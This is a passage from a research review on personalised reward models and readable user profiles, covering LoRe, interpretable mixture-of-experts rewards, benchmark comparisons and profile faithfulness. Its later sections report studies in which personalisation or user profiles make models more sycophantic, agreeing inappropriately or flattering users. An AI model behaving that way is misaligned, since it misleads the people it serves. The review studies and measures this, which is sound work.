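Here $e(x,y)$ is a vector of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for a response, and the columns of $V$ are the shared directions. All users share the weights $\bar w$, and $\delta_u$ is the difference between user $u$'s weights and $\bar w$. With eight directions, $\delta_u$ has eight numbers per user and $V$ has 32,768 in total. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero turns the system into an ordinary reward model, so the resulting change in accuracy measures the contribution of personalization.

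The personal part had no measurable benefit on Community Alignment, where it changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The result was the same when the test included only people with at least 200 pairs. For 60 new users, fitting a personal part to five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and the loss shrank towards zero with more pairs. Eldagla and colleagues also found no benefit on PRISM, which has much less data per person.

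The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. With simulated users who often disagreed, a user's own direction predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared direction predicted 52%. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They accept that real preferences may be weaker, or may not show up in this reward model's vectors.

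These results also correct the accuracy reported earlier for LoRe. The code that Bose and colleagues released wrote each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected response from its punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. They report tracing the difference to this bug in private correspondence with Bose and colleagues. On Community Alignment, LoRe correctly predicted 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of new ones, three points below the original reward model. That gap is estimation error, and most of it must come from the shared directions, since LoRe nearly matched the original model when it had only one shared direction.

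Movva and colleagues did find a small gain on Community Alignment from personalising a single named feature, whether a response uses paragraphs instead of lists. One weight on a feature that people visibly disagree about may be easier to estimate than eight weights on directions fitted mostly to preferences people share. The two studies used different annotators and different measures of accuracy, so this explanation is a guess.

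A list can also be too short. *PrefReward* (2026) builds user profiles from preference labels and reports weaker personalisation with 5 or 10 labels than with 41. It measures personalisation by how many words and phrases a generated text shares with a reference text, so the result doesn't show how much less accurately a short list would predict choices.

### A reward model with readable experts

The approximation argument treats readability as a restriction, and restrictions can only reduce how well a model fits unlimited data. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, tested a restriction of this kind on a mixture-of-experts reward model. This model has several experts, which are small scoring functions on top of the same language model, and a router, which reads the prompt and decides how much each expert counts:

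$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,r_k(x,y),\qquad \pi_k(x)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k\pi_k(x)=1.$$

In conventional training, the router gives every expert nearly the same weight on every prompt, and the experts behave similarly. Wang and colleagues added three penalties. One pushes the router to concentrate on a few experts for each prompt, another pushes it to use all experts about equally over the whole dataset, and a third discourages correlation between the experts' reward differences. They kept the data and architecture the same.

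They first trained on Reddit answers from four broad fields, such as cooking and fiction, without labelling the fields. In the readable version, 84.8% of the prompts that an expert weighed most heavily came from a single field, compared with 60.8% in the conventional version. To test personalisation, they used a dataset in which the preferred response depends on a stated criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. They treated each of seven criteria as a new preference and let the router adjust to 50 examples while the experts stayed fixed. These are the accuracies, with the gain from adjusting in brackets:

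| Training data and base model | General accuracy, conventional | General accuracy, readable | New preferences, conventional | New preferences, readable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit answers, 3B | 72.88% | 70.18% | – | – |
| preference-700K, 3B | 84.82% | 83.78% | 53.47% (+9.57) | 72.10% (+25.81) |
| preference-700K, 8B | 82.56% | 82.64% | 65.92% (+21.49) | 80.21% (+36.09) |
| LMArena, 3B | 61.10% | 60.22% | 78.71% (+16.38) | 79.18% (+21.78) |

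The largest loss in accuracy from readability, 2.7 points, and the 25.81-point gain come from models trained on different data. For the model with the 25.81-point gain, readability lowered general accuracy by 1.0 point, and with the larger base model there was no loss. The 2.7-point loss is uncertain because the Reddit test set has only 1,497 pairs. If the two models disagree on a quarter of them, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

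Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to routing mistakes, because the best expert often didn't get the most weight in the two broadest fields. However, their results by field don't match their overall result. In the run they analyse, the changes for the four fields imply that the readable model was 4 points worse overall than an ordinary reward model, but they report a gap of 0.9 points.

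The gain on new preferences is easier to explain. The router's weights are positive and add up to one, as in LoRe, so if every expert favours response A over response B, no choice of weights can help a user who prefers B. If two experts disagree, with reward differences (A minus B) of 1.0 and −0.6, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give −0.28, which favours B. On the Reddit data, the readable experts' reward differences had an average correlation of 0.01, compared with 0.59 for the conventional experts.

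This explanation requires the experts to be different, but not readable, so an unreadable model with equally varied experts might adapt just as well. One setting of the penalties produced nearly uncorrelated experts with a purity of only 54.8%, but Wang and colleagues didn't report how well that model adapts. With LMArena as training data, an ensemble of 20 reward models without specialised experts ended slightly ahead of the readable model, at 79.97%.

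The experts also differ from named attributes in that nobody defined them beforehand. After training, a language model named each expert based on the 20 prompts that gave it the most weight, so the names describe prompts, for example "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a reader can learn from such a name where an expert is used, but not which responses it favours. When they adjusted the model to prefer innovative responses, the expert for questions with a factual error, a logical fallacy or an absurd premise gained the most weight. They call this match interpretable, but a user who saw that expert's name in their profile would learn little about their own taste.

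A stated criterion is also simpler than a person's preferences. Wang and colleagues tested five simulated users from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which each user's reward is a weighted sum of the scores of ten existing reward models. After adjusting to 50 examples, the readable model reached 94.1% accuracy and the conventional one 92.7%. An ordinary reward model with no personal adjustment reached 92.4%, so adjustment helped much less than it had on the seven criteria.

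### Eight methods on the same users

Most papers on personalisation use their own data, which makes their accuracies hard to compare. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, ran eight methods on three datasets. The PersonalLLM data has eight simulated users, each of whom is one of the existing reward models. The Reddit summaries supplied the five most active labellers. The third dataset comes from *Personalized Soups* and has six simulated users with opposing wishes about expertise, informativeness and style. These are the accuracies of six of the methods with the largest training sets:

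| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | Personalized Soups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Three similar past choices in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| A separate reward model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Reward model with P-RLHF's user vectors | 88% | 68% | 86% |

User vectors did best on every dataset. Their lead over an ordinary reward model was 4 points on the Reddit summaries, where each labeller agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time, and 37 points on the Personalized Soups data. In 98% of the Personalized Soups pairs, at least 30% of the users disagreed with the majority, which is far more conflict than ordinary feedback would contain.

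Which method was more accurate depended on the amount of data. With 1,000 training samples from Personalized Soups, separate models reached 74% and user vectors 55%. With 10,000 samples, separate models reached 79% and user vectors 83%. Separate models did better with less data even though they have far more parameters to fit for each person. This is probably because the shared model must first learn how to use the vectors, which takes a lot of data when users contradict one another on nearly every pair. Learning shared features can therefore be the part that needs the most data, as the formula with $b$ suggests.

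Sharing a model across users can also reduce accuracy for an unusual user. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model predicted 71% of this user's choices, while the model with user vectors predicted 57% and the ordinary reward model 35%. VPL scored the same as the ordinary reward model for all eight users, to two decimal places. This is consistent with posterior collapse, in which the vector has no effect on the reward model's output, but it could also be a copying error in the table.

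New users needed to supply less data. On PersonalLLM, GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 preference pairs from a new user, compared with 74% for an ordinary reward model. The simulated users never contradict themselves, so real people would probably have to supply more pairs.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether personalisation damages a reward model's other abilities. They took a model that recognised the safer response in 92% of test pairs and the better-reasoned one in 84%, and trained it further on each user's choices. After training on Personalized Soups, its accuracy fell to 82% on safety and 77% on reasoning. Safety accuracy fell to 88% after training on PersonalLLM and hardly changed after training on the Reddit summaries. They call the losses a "personalization tax" and warn of a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning.

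In the control experiment, training one model on all the Personalized Soups users together, without personalisation, lowered safety to 70% and reasoning to 58%. This suggests that further training on this data, rather than personalisation, caused the decline, and that fitting each user separately reduced it. These safety tests didn't include user vectors or named attributes, so they can't show whether either is safer.

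### The missing direct test

None of the eight methods uses named attributes. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of a predefined attribute list with learned embeddings on the same users' preference pairs. Yu and colleagues did not include embeddings in EXACT's comparison. SynthesizeMe compares three embedding methods with written personas and example choices rather than a predefined attribute list. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) also compares a written persona with VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe, and scores each method by how much its chosen text overlaps with a reference text.

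The closest test of this is a side result from Wang and colleagues. They included ArmoRM, a reward model whose experts learned from responses annotated for named attributes, and let its router adjust to the same 50 examples. Its accuracy on the seven criteria rose by only 0.63 points, to 42.87%. This is weak evidence against predefined attributes, because accuracy didn't change on five of the seven criteria, which suggests that the adjustment barely moved ArmoRM's weights. ArmoRM also differs from the other models in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using named attributes.

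In Reddit communities with plenty of votes, PrefPalette reached 84.0% accuracy with attribute scores and 84.9% with hidden states, a rough indication of how much readable scores reduce accuracy when everything else is similar. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, however, a readable model was much more accurate than an existing reward model. A language model proposed 12 features from training examples, such as the number of headings and whether a response makes unwarranted assumptions about the user, and a logistic regression learned one weight for each. The regression predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people it had never seen, compared with 58.8% for the reward model. But only the regression had learned from other participants in the study, and it used the same 12 weights for everyone.

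Simulated users can't show whether readability reduces predictive accuracy, because the way researchers create each set of users favours one form of representation. A PersonalLLM user is a weighted sum of ten reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The Personalized Soups users differ on three named qualities, so a list of those qualities would have almost no approximation error.

A fair test would take real users and give each method the same base model and the same pairs. It would compare fitted weights on named attributes with an equal number of weights on learned features, and include an ordinary reward model as a baseline. Researchers would need to vary both the number of pairs from each user and the number of other users. They could also fit a combined reward,

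$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_a w_{ua}\,s_a(x,y)+\lambda_u^\top\phi(x,y),$$

in which the learned part $\lambda_u^\top\phi$ only has to explain what the named attributes miss. If the learned part improved predictions for new pairs, the list would be leaving something out, and the size of the improvement would indicate how much.

Even if embeddings were clearly more accurate, readable profiles might still be able to express enough to predict a user's preferences. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026), a paper on retrieval, describes written profiles as interpretable but difficult to optimise. Its method rewards a language model for writing profiles whose embeddings lie close to the items a user wants. If this kind of training closed the accuracy gap, the gap would have come from how systems write profiles rather than from the use of words.

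### The ceiling that inconsistent choices set

People's inconsistency limits how accurately any representation can predict their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs twice and agreed with themselves 68% of the time. If every pair is equally hard, they chose the response they usually prefer 80% of the time, so the best possible method would match 80% of the recorded choices.

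The assumption that every pair is equally hard makes this estimate too high. Suppose instead that people are certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They would still agree with themselves 68% of the time (on all of the certain pairs and half of the others), but the best possible accuracy would also be 68%. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs that produce 68% agreement give a ceiling between 68% and 80%. With only 75 repeated judgements, the true range could be several points higher or lower.

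*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% agreement that people showed when they had a strong preference. But the maximum accuracy a model could reach may be higher than the agreement rate. If all the strong preferences were equally reliable, the maximum would be about 85%, which is 12 points above the model's accuracy.

Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. They base this on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of a questionnaire's reliability, for which 0.7 to 0.9 is desirable. Alpha isn't the share of choices people repeat when asked again, so 0.9 can't serve directly as a limit on pairwise accuracy. But they are right that personalisation can gain at most the difference between an ordinary reward model's accuracy and the limit set by people's inconsistency. Eldagla and colleagues' common direction predicted 63%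 of choices on PRISM. If PRISM users are as consistent as those ten people, personalisation could add at most 5 to 17 percentage points.

Inconsistency also makes any difference between named attributes and embeddings harder to see. Suppose an embedding identifies the response a user usually prefers 90% of the time and an attribute list does so 80% of the time. If a fifth of the recorded choices are mistakes, the measured accuracies are

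$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%.$$

Noise in the test pairs shrinks a true gap of 10 points to 6, so researchers need almost three times as many pairs to detect it. Noise also affects the training pairs. The less consistent people are, the more training pairs a large model fitted to one person needs to overtake a short list of attributes. In the example with 5 attributes and 50 numbers, doubling the noise variance doubles both estimation terms and moves the crossing point from 150 pairs to 300.

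## What a readable profile allows, and how to test whether it is true

A readable profile could be worth some lost accuracy if people can use it to check and correct the system. Papers often call a profile interpretable simply because it consists of ordinary words, but the term can stand for four different claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
| --- | --- |
| A person can understand the profile | Several readers see the profile and two responses, and agree on which response it favours |
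| The profile is faithful | The system favours the response that those readers expect, even when other properties of the responses vary |
| Editing it works | Changing one entry changes the output in that respect and leaves the rest alone |
| The user recognises it as correct | The user accepts its entries, and can tell the profile from somebody else's |

### When "formal" means "long"

Suppose Ben's profile has a single entry, "formal +0.8". Any reader would understand it to mean that Ben likes formal responses. In fact he likes long ones, and the formal responses in his feedback were usually longer. Suppose also that the instruction to be formal makes a model write more, so that long responses get high "formal" scores whatever their wording:

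| Score on "formal" | Short response | Long response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal wording | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Formal wording | 0.7 | 2.7 |

Readers of the profile would expect the system to favour a short formal response over a long informal one. But the long response scores 1.5 higher, which gives it a 77% chance of being Ben's choice, so the profile isn't faithful. Editing the profile doesn't work either. If Ben sets the weight to zero to get friendlier wording, he will mostly get shorter answers. He also wouldn't recognise himself in the entry.

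If the score measured formality correctly, the system would favour formal wording. The profile would be faithful to the system, and editing it would work, but the profile would still be wrong about Ben, because his choices never separated formality from length. To discover the error, a developer would need to ask Ben or show him pairs in which formality and length vary separately.

Length can easily mislead a system in this way. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back after two years to compare four models. Each additional 100 characters in a model's first response was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. At that rate, a response 300 characters longer has nearly four times the odds of being chosen.

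### Edits that leave the recommendations unchanged

The most detailed evidence on editing profiles comes from recommender systems. In 2024 Ramos and colleagues built one in which a language model summarises a user's reviews as a written profile. A second model uses the profile to predict how many stars the user would give an item, and users can edit the profile to get different recommendations. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) confirmed that the predictions are about as accurate as those of standard methods, then tested profile editing.

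Replacing a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime and mystery thrillers raised predicted ratings for everything, including crime films by 0.09 stars, action films by 0.07 and romances by 0.06. The differences between genres could easily be chance. Crime films rose from 28% to 30% of the top 50 recommendations.

The edit did change the model's internal activations. Mamie and van den Bergh also pushed those activations directly from romance towards crime. The probability of crime, as measured by a simple classifier that reads the activations, rose from 6% to 100%, but crime films moved by at most 0.2 places on average in a list of 330. A developer who checked only the activations would have concluded that editing works.

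The model had mostly learned to add a number for the user to a number for the item:

$$\hat y_{ui}\approx a_u+b_i,\qquad \hat y_{ui}-\hat y_{uj}\approx b_i-b_j.$$

The user's number $a_u$ cancels when we compare two items, so everybody gets nearly the same ranking. To check whether the model personalised its rankings, Mamie and van den Bergh had it rank one film a user had liked against 99 films the user had never reviewed. On average, it placed the liked film above 51% of the others, compared with 50% for guessing and 70% for ranking by popularity.

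They blame the training objective instead of the written profile. The model was trained to predict ratings of items that users had already chosen to review, so its training data contained no mismatches between users and items. A standard method without written profiles reached 81% when trained to rank items, while one trained to predict ratings reached 55%. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining the profile model to rank items. Training on pairwise feedback should avoid this particular failure, because $a_u$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so it can't improve the predictions. A model can still learn to ignore the profile, as VPL's reward model ignored its vectors.

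Highlighting the most influential words in a profile, a common way to explain a prediction, failed as a test of faithfulness here. Eleven of the 20 words measured as most influential were still in the top 20 when the researchers used a model with random weights.

### Whether the record supports the profile

A profile can also contain claims that the user's record doesn't support. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) had language models list people's interests from their activity on a short-video platform and cite the videos behind each interest. A judge model removed irrelevant citations. An interest then counted as verified if, for example, the user had liked or shared two of the remaining videos or watched three at length, and hadn't skipped too many.

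DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 82% and a recall of 44% across broad categories of interest in the main dataset. Every other model also had higher precision than recall, so the profiles typically omit more interests than they wrongly include. The true recall is probably even lower, because the researchers counted only categories that at least one tested model could verify.

Fostiropoulos and colleagues also compared profiles with the interests that 593 real users had reported in a survey. Scoring by survey answers and scoring by evidence ranked eight models similarly, with a correlation of 0.67, though with so few models a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A model's two scores were often far apart. For GPT-OSS-120B, 59% of the predicted interests matched the users' reports, but only 32% of its categories had enough evidence. A model can guess an interest correctly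 from a single clue, so a user may find a profile accurate even when the record barely supports it.

Fostiropoulos and colleagues liken groundedness to faithfulness, but a profile can fit the record perfectly and still have no effect on the recommendations. Researchers can check a profile more directly when they already know the user's preference. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels each profile by whether it states the known preference, generalises it, omits it or contradicts it.

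### True facts that don't settle a preference

Even a correct profile may not determine what somebody wants. A profile can correctly describe Ana as outgoing without showing whether an assistant should suggest a practical plan or a new way of looking at the problem when she is upset. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases using 3,504 fictional people and their conversations. In one task, a model has to infer a person's personality from talk about work and hobbies, choose a way of coping that psychological research links to that personality, and write a supportive reply.

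Models chose the right strategy 21% of the time without any history, 24% with a written summary of it and 18% after fine-tuning on such examples. Fine-tuned models were right every time when the history stated the preferred strategy outright. Stating the personality trait instead only raised accuracy from about 18% to between 21% and 22%, which could be chance with 128 test cases. The models therefore needed both the right fact about a person and the rule that connects it to a preference. Worked examples that spelled out the rule raised accuracy by 44 points.

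A rule about people in general can be wrong about an individual. The benchmark counts a reply as correct if it follows the published link between personality and coping, so it can't show whether a real outgoing person would like the reply. Jiang and colleagues describe such links as weak priors, for use when nothing better is known, and warn that they shouldn't override what a user says or chooses.

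Real users' ratings in PRISM-X fit this warning. When the prompt contained only demographic facts, such as age and employment, responses averaged 52 out of 100. Adding GPT-4o's written summary of the person's preferences and past choices raised the average to 59, about the same as the ordinary model with no information about the person. The model with P-RLHF's user vectors averaged 65, but the vectors accounted for only about 1.5 points of its lead, since a model trained on everybody's choices without vectors did almost as well. The models given written profiles didn't have this extra training, and the profiles also led to shorter responses, so the comparison doesn't show that vectors represent people better than prose.

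### Users reading their own profiles

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. Each inference linked to the messages it was based on. Participants rated 77% of 215 inferences as accurate. They had picked half of these inferences because they stood out, and the system had picked the rest as the most sensitive, so the 77% doesn't measure the accuracy of a typical inference.

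The system made some errors because it misread the purpose of a message. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the system took a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had asked for something once, and the system recorded it as a habit. Participants wanted to correct such errors, but they also objected to some accurate inferences. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. A correction button wouldn't help that user, who wants to restrict an accurate entry.

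A user's approval of a profile entry is weaker evidence than their objection, because vague entries are easy to accept. The personas that Ryan and colleagues generated also often seemed to fit people other than their subjects. Mixing in entries from another person's profile would show how readily users agree with anything plausible. Monteiro and colleagues didn't do this or measure whether corrections led to better responses.

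People recognise their own words more reliably. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning PRISM participants the wishes they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still applied, though 47% edited them. Participants also found it more acceptable for a system to learn from stated preferences and ratings (74 out of 100) than from passive inference (53).

### What people say and what they choose

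People's stated preferences can be stable without matching their behaviour. The original PRISM study found only a weak link between the qualities people called important and their reasons for particular choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) analysed ratings from 1,396 of those participants and found that the strength of the link depends on how an attribute is measured. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on text measures meant to capture it.

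This suggests that some of the apparent conflict between what people say they prefer and what they choose comes from poor attribute scores. If Ana says she values directness and then picks responses with a low "direct" score, the score may be wrong. Choices are limited evidence too, because the participants had a median of six conversations each and Chen and Zheng could estimate individual weights only poorly.

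But people misjudge themselves. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as their most important reason for wanting help with writing, but it had almost no relation to their choices. The effort a task required correlated with their choices at 0.60. Users gave urgency and effort nearly equal average ranks, 2.06 and 2.18, so they were wrong about urgency more than they overlooked effort. In an experiment, Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that as few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as a prompt they had written. Participants often picked the less accurate of the two methods when given the choice.

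### When a user deletes an attribute their choices support

Suppose Ana's choices support a weight of 0.6 on "sycophant" and she deletes it. The entry may be wrong, since some of her choices are mistakes and the score may measure something else. She may also accept that she picks flattering responses but not want them, just as someone cutting down on sugar may ask a friend not to offer them biscuits. Her choices then predict her behaviour correctly but don't give the assistant a good reason to flatter her. In both cases, the assistant should follow her deletion when it writes.

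There is less reason to honor Ana's deletion when she has misjudged her own taste. She might delete "concise" because she thinks of herself as a patient reader, and then stop reading the longer answers halfway through. The assistant could give her a short and a long answer to one of her recent questions and let her compare. This test works for matters of style. If she deleted a preference for flattery, the test would only repeat the kind of choice she has already disowned, so the deletion should stand without one.

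Carrying out a deletion is harder than it looks. Suppose the differences in "sycophant" and "empathetic" scores have equal spread and a correlation of $\rho$. If the system removes "sycophant" and fits a linear regression to the same choices again, the other weight becomes

$$w'_{\text{empathetic}}=w_{\text{empathetic}}+\rho\,w_{\text{sycophant}}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5 and an original weight of 0.2 on "empathetic", the new weight is $0.2+0.5\times0.6=0.5$, so "empathetic" now carries part of the preference for flattery. Drift's separate sums contain this overlap from the start, so deleting one entry doesn't remove it. A system can avoid this by estimating both weights and setting "sycophant" to zero only when it generates text. But it then has to keep the estimate that Ana deleted, which would be unacceptable for something like a health condition. For those attributes, it is safer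 to also discard the choices that reveal them, even if this reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Finding flattery in a list or an embedding

A user who sees "sycophant" in a list of attributes can refuse flattery without any technical knowledge, and a developer can block the attribute for everybody. With an embedding, somebody has to test for the tendency. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had a language model grade responses for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and the two models trained on participants' choices scored half a point higher than the two without this training. Participants rated responses 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy, with length and the other graded traits held constant. One of the two trained models had no user vectors, so training can also put flattery into the shared model, where no user's profile would show it.

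Testing an embedding can be simple if the reward is a dot product. A developer writes flattering and frank versions of the same responses and averages the difference in their features. If the average is $\bar d=(0.5,0.3)$ and Ana's vector is $\lambda=(1,2)$, the flattering version gets $\lambda^\top\bar d=1.1$ more reward, which means a 75% chance that she picks it. In the other version of her embedding from the earlier example, her vector is $(1,1)$ and the average difference is $(0.8,0.3)$, which again gives 1.1. The test result is therefore meaningful even though the entries of the vector have no fixed meaning. A developer still has to think of testing for flattery, just as someone writing a list of attributes has to think of including it.

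Deleting "sycophant" from a profile may not be enough either, because "supportive" may produce some of the same behaviour. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, then trained a small model on the resulting grades. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that validate the user's views, and the model trained on them wrongly agreed 6 percentage points more often than one trained on instructions for the opposite value. The average gap was 3 points across 20 values that the researchers had picked as likely to have this effect, but 20 random values gave mixed results.

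### Profiles that make a model agree more

A profile can also make a model more sycophantic without mentioning sycophancy, so a reader who checks it for objectionable words can miss the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited agreement, each written for a particular fictional person. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 points. Adding a profile of somebody else changed the rate little.

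When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the sycophancy rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no profile. This suggests leaving the profile out when a question has a correct answer. The messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so the figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

Other studies find mixed results. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalisation made most of the nine models more emotionally supportive when people asked for personal advice, but the models accepted the user's framing of the problem less often. A developer therefore needs to measure warmth and agreement separately. *OP-Bench*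 (2026) has separate tests for whether a model accepts false facts, confirms memories it has no record of, or defers to exaggerated values.

### Privacy, manipulation and misplaced trust

A readable profile exposes personal information to anyone who obtains it. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, some accurate inferences made participants uncomfortable, such as those about gender identity in legal records and unpublished research. Participants rated their comfort with the AI platform using an inference at 3.75 out of 5, but only 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. Who can use a profile therefore matters as much as what it contains. An embedding reveals less at a glance, but it isn't private, since Kozaczuk and colleagues could search embeddings for new parents. Users also can't object to a sensitive inference in an embedding if they can't see it.

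Readability also makes a profile easier to misuse. A salesperson or campaigner who reads that somebody responds to empathy and distrusts experts knows how to approach them, and can give the same description to any language model to write messages. An embedding could be misused this way only by someone with access to its reward model, who could generate many messages and send the one with the highest score. None of the studies here measures how much more persuasive a readable profile makes a manipulator.

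Readers may also trust a profile because it sounds plausible. Fostiropoulos and colleagues cite user studies in which people found a language model's explanations convincing but often couldn't tell whether they were invented. PrefPalette's community profiles also look reasonable, but the correlations offered to support them are very weak. An interface could show the evidence next to each entry, for example that "formal" rests on 14 choices and that the formal response was also longer in 12 of them. Ben could then see why his profile was wrong.
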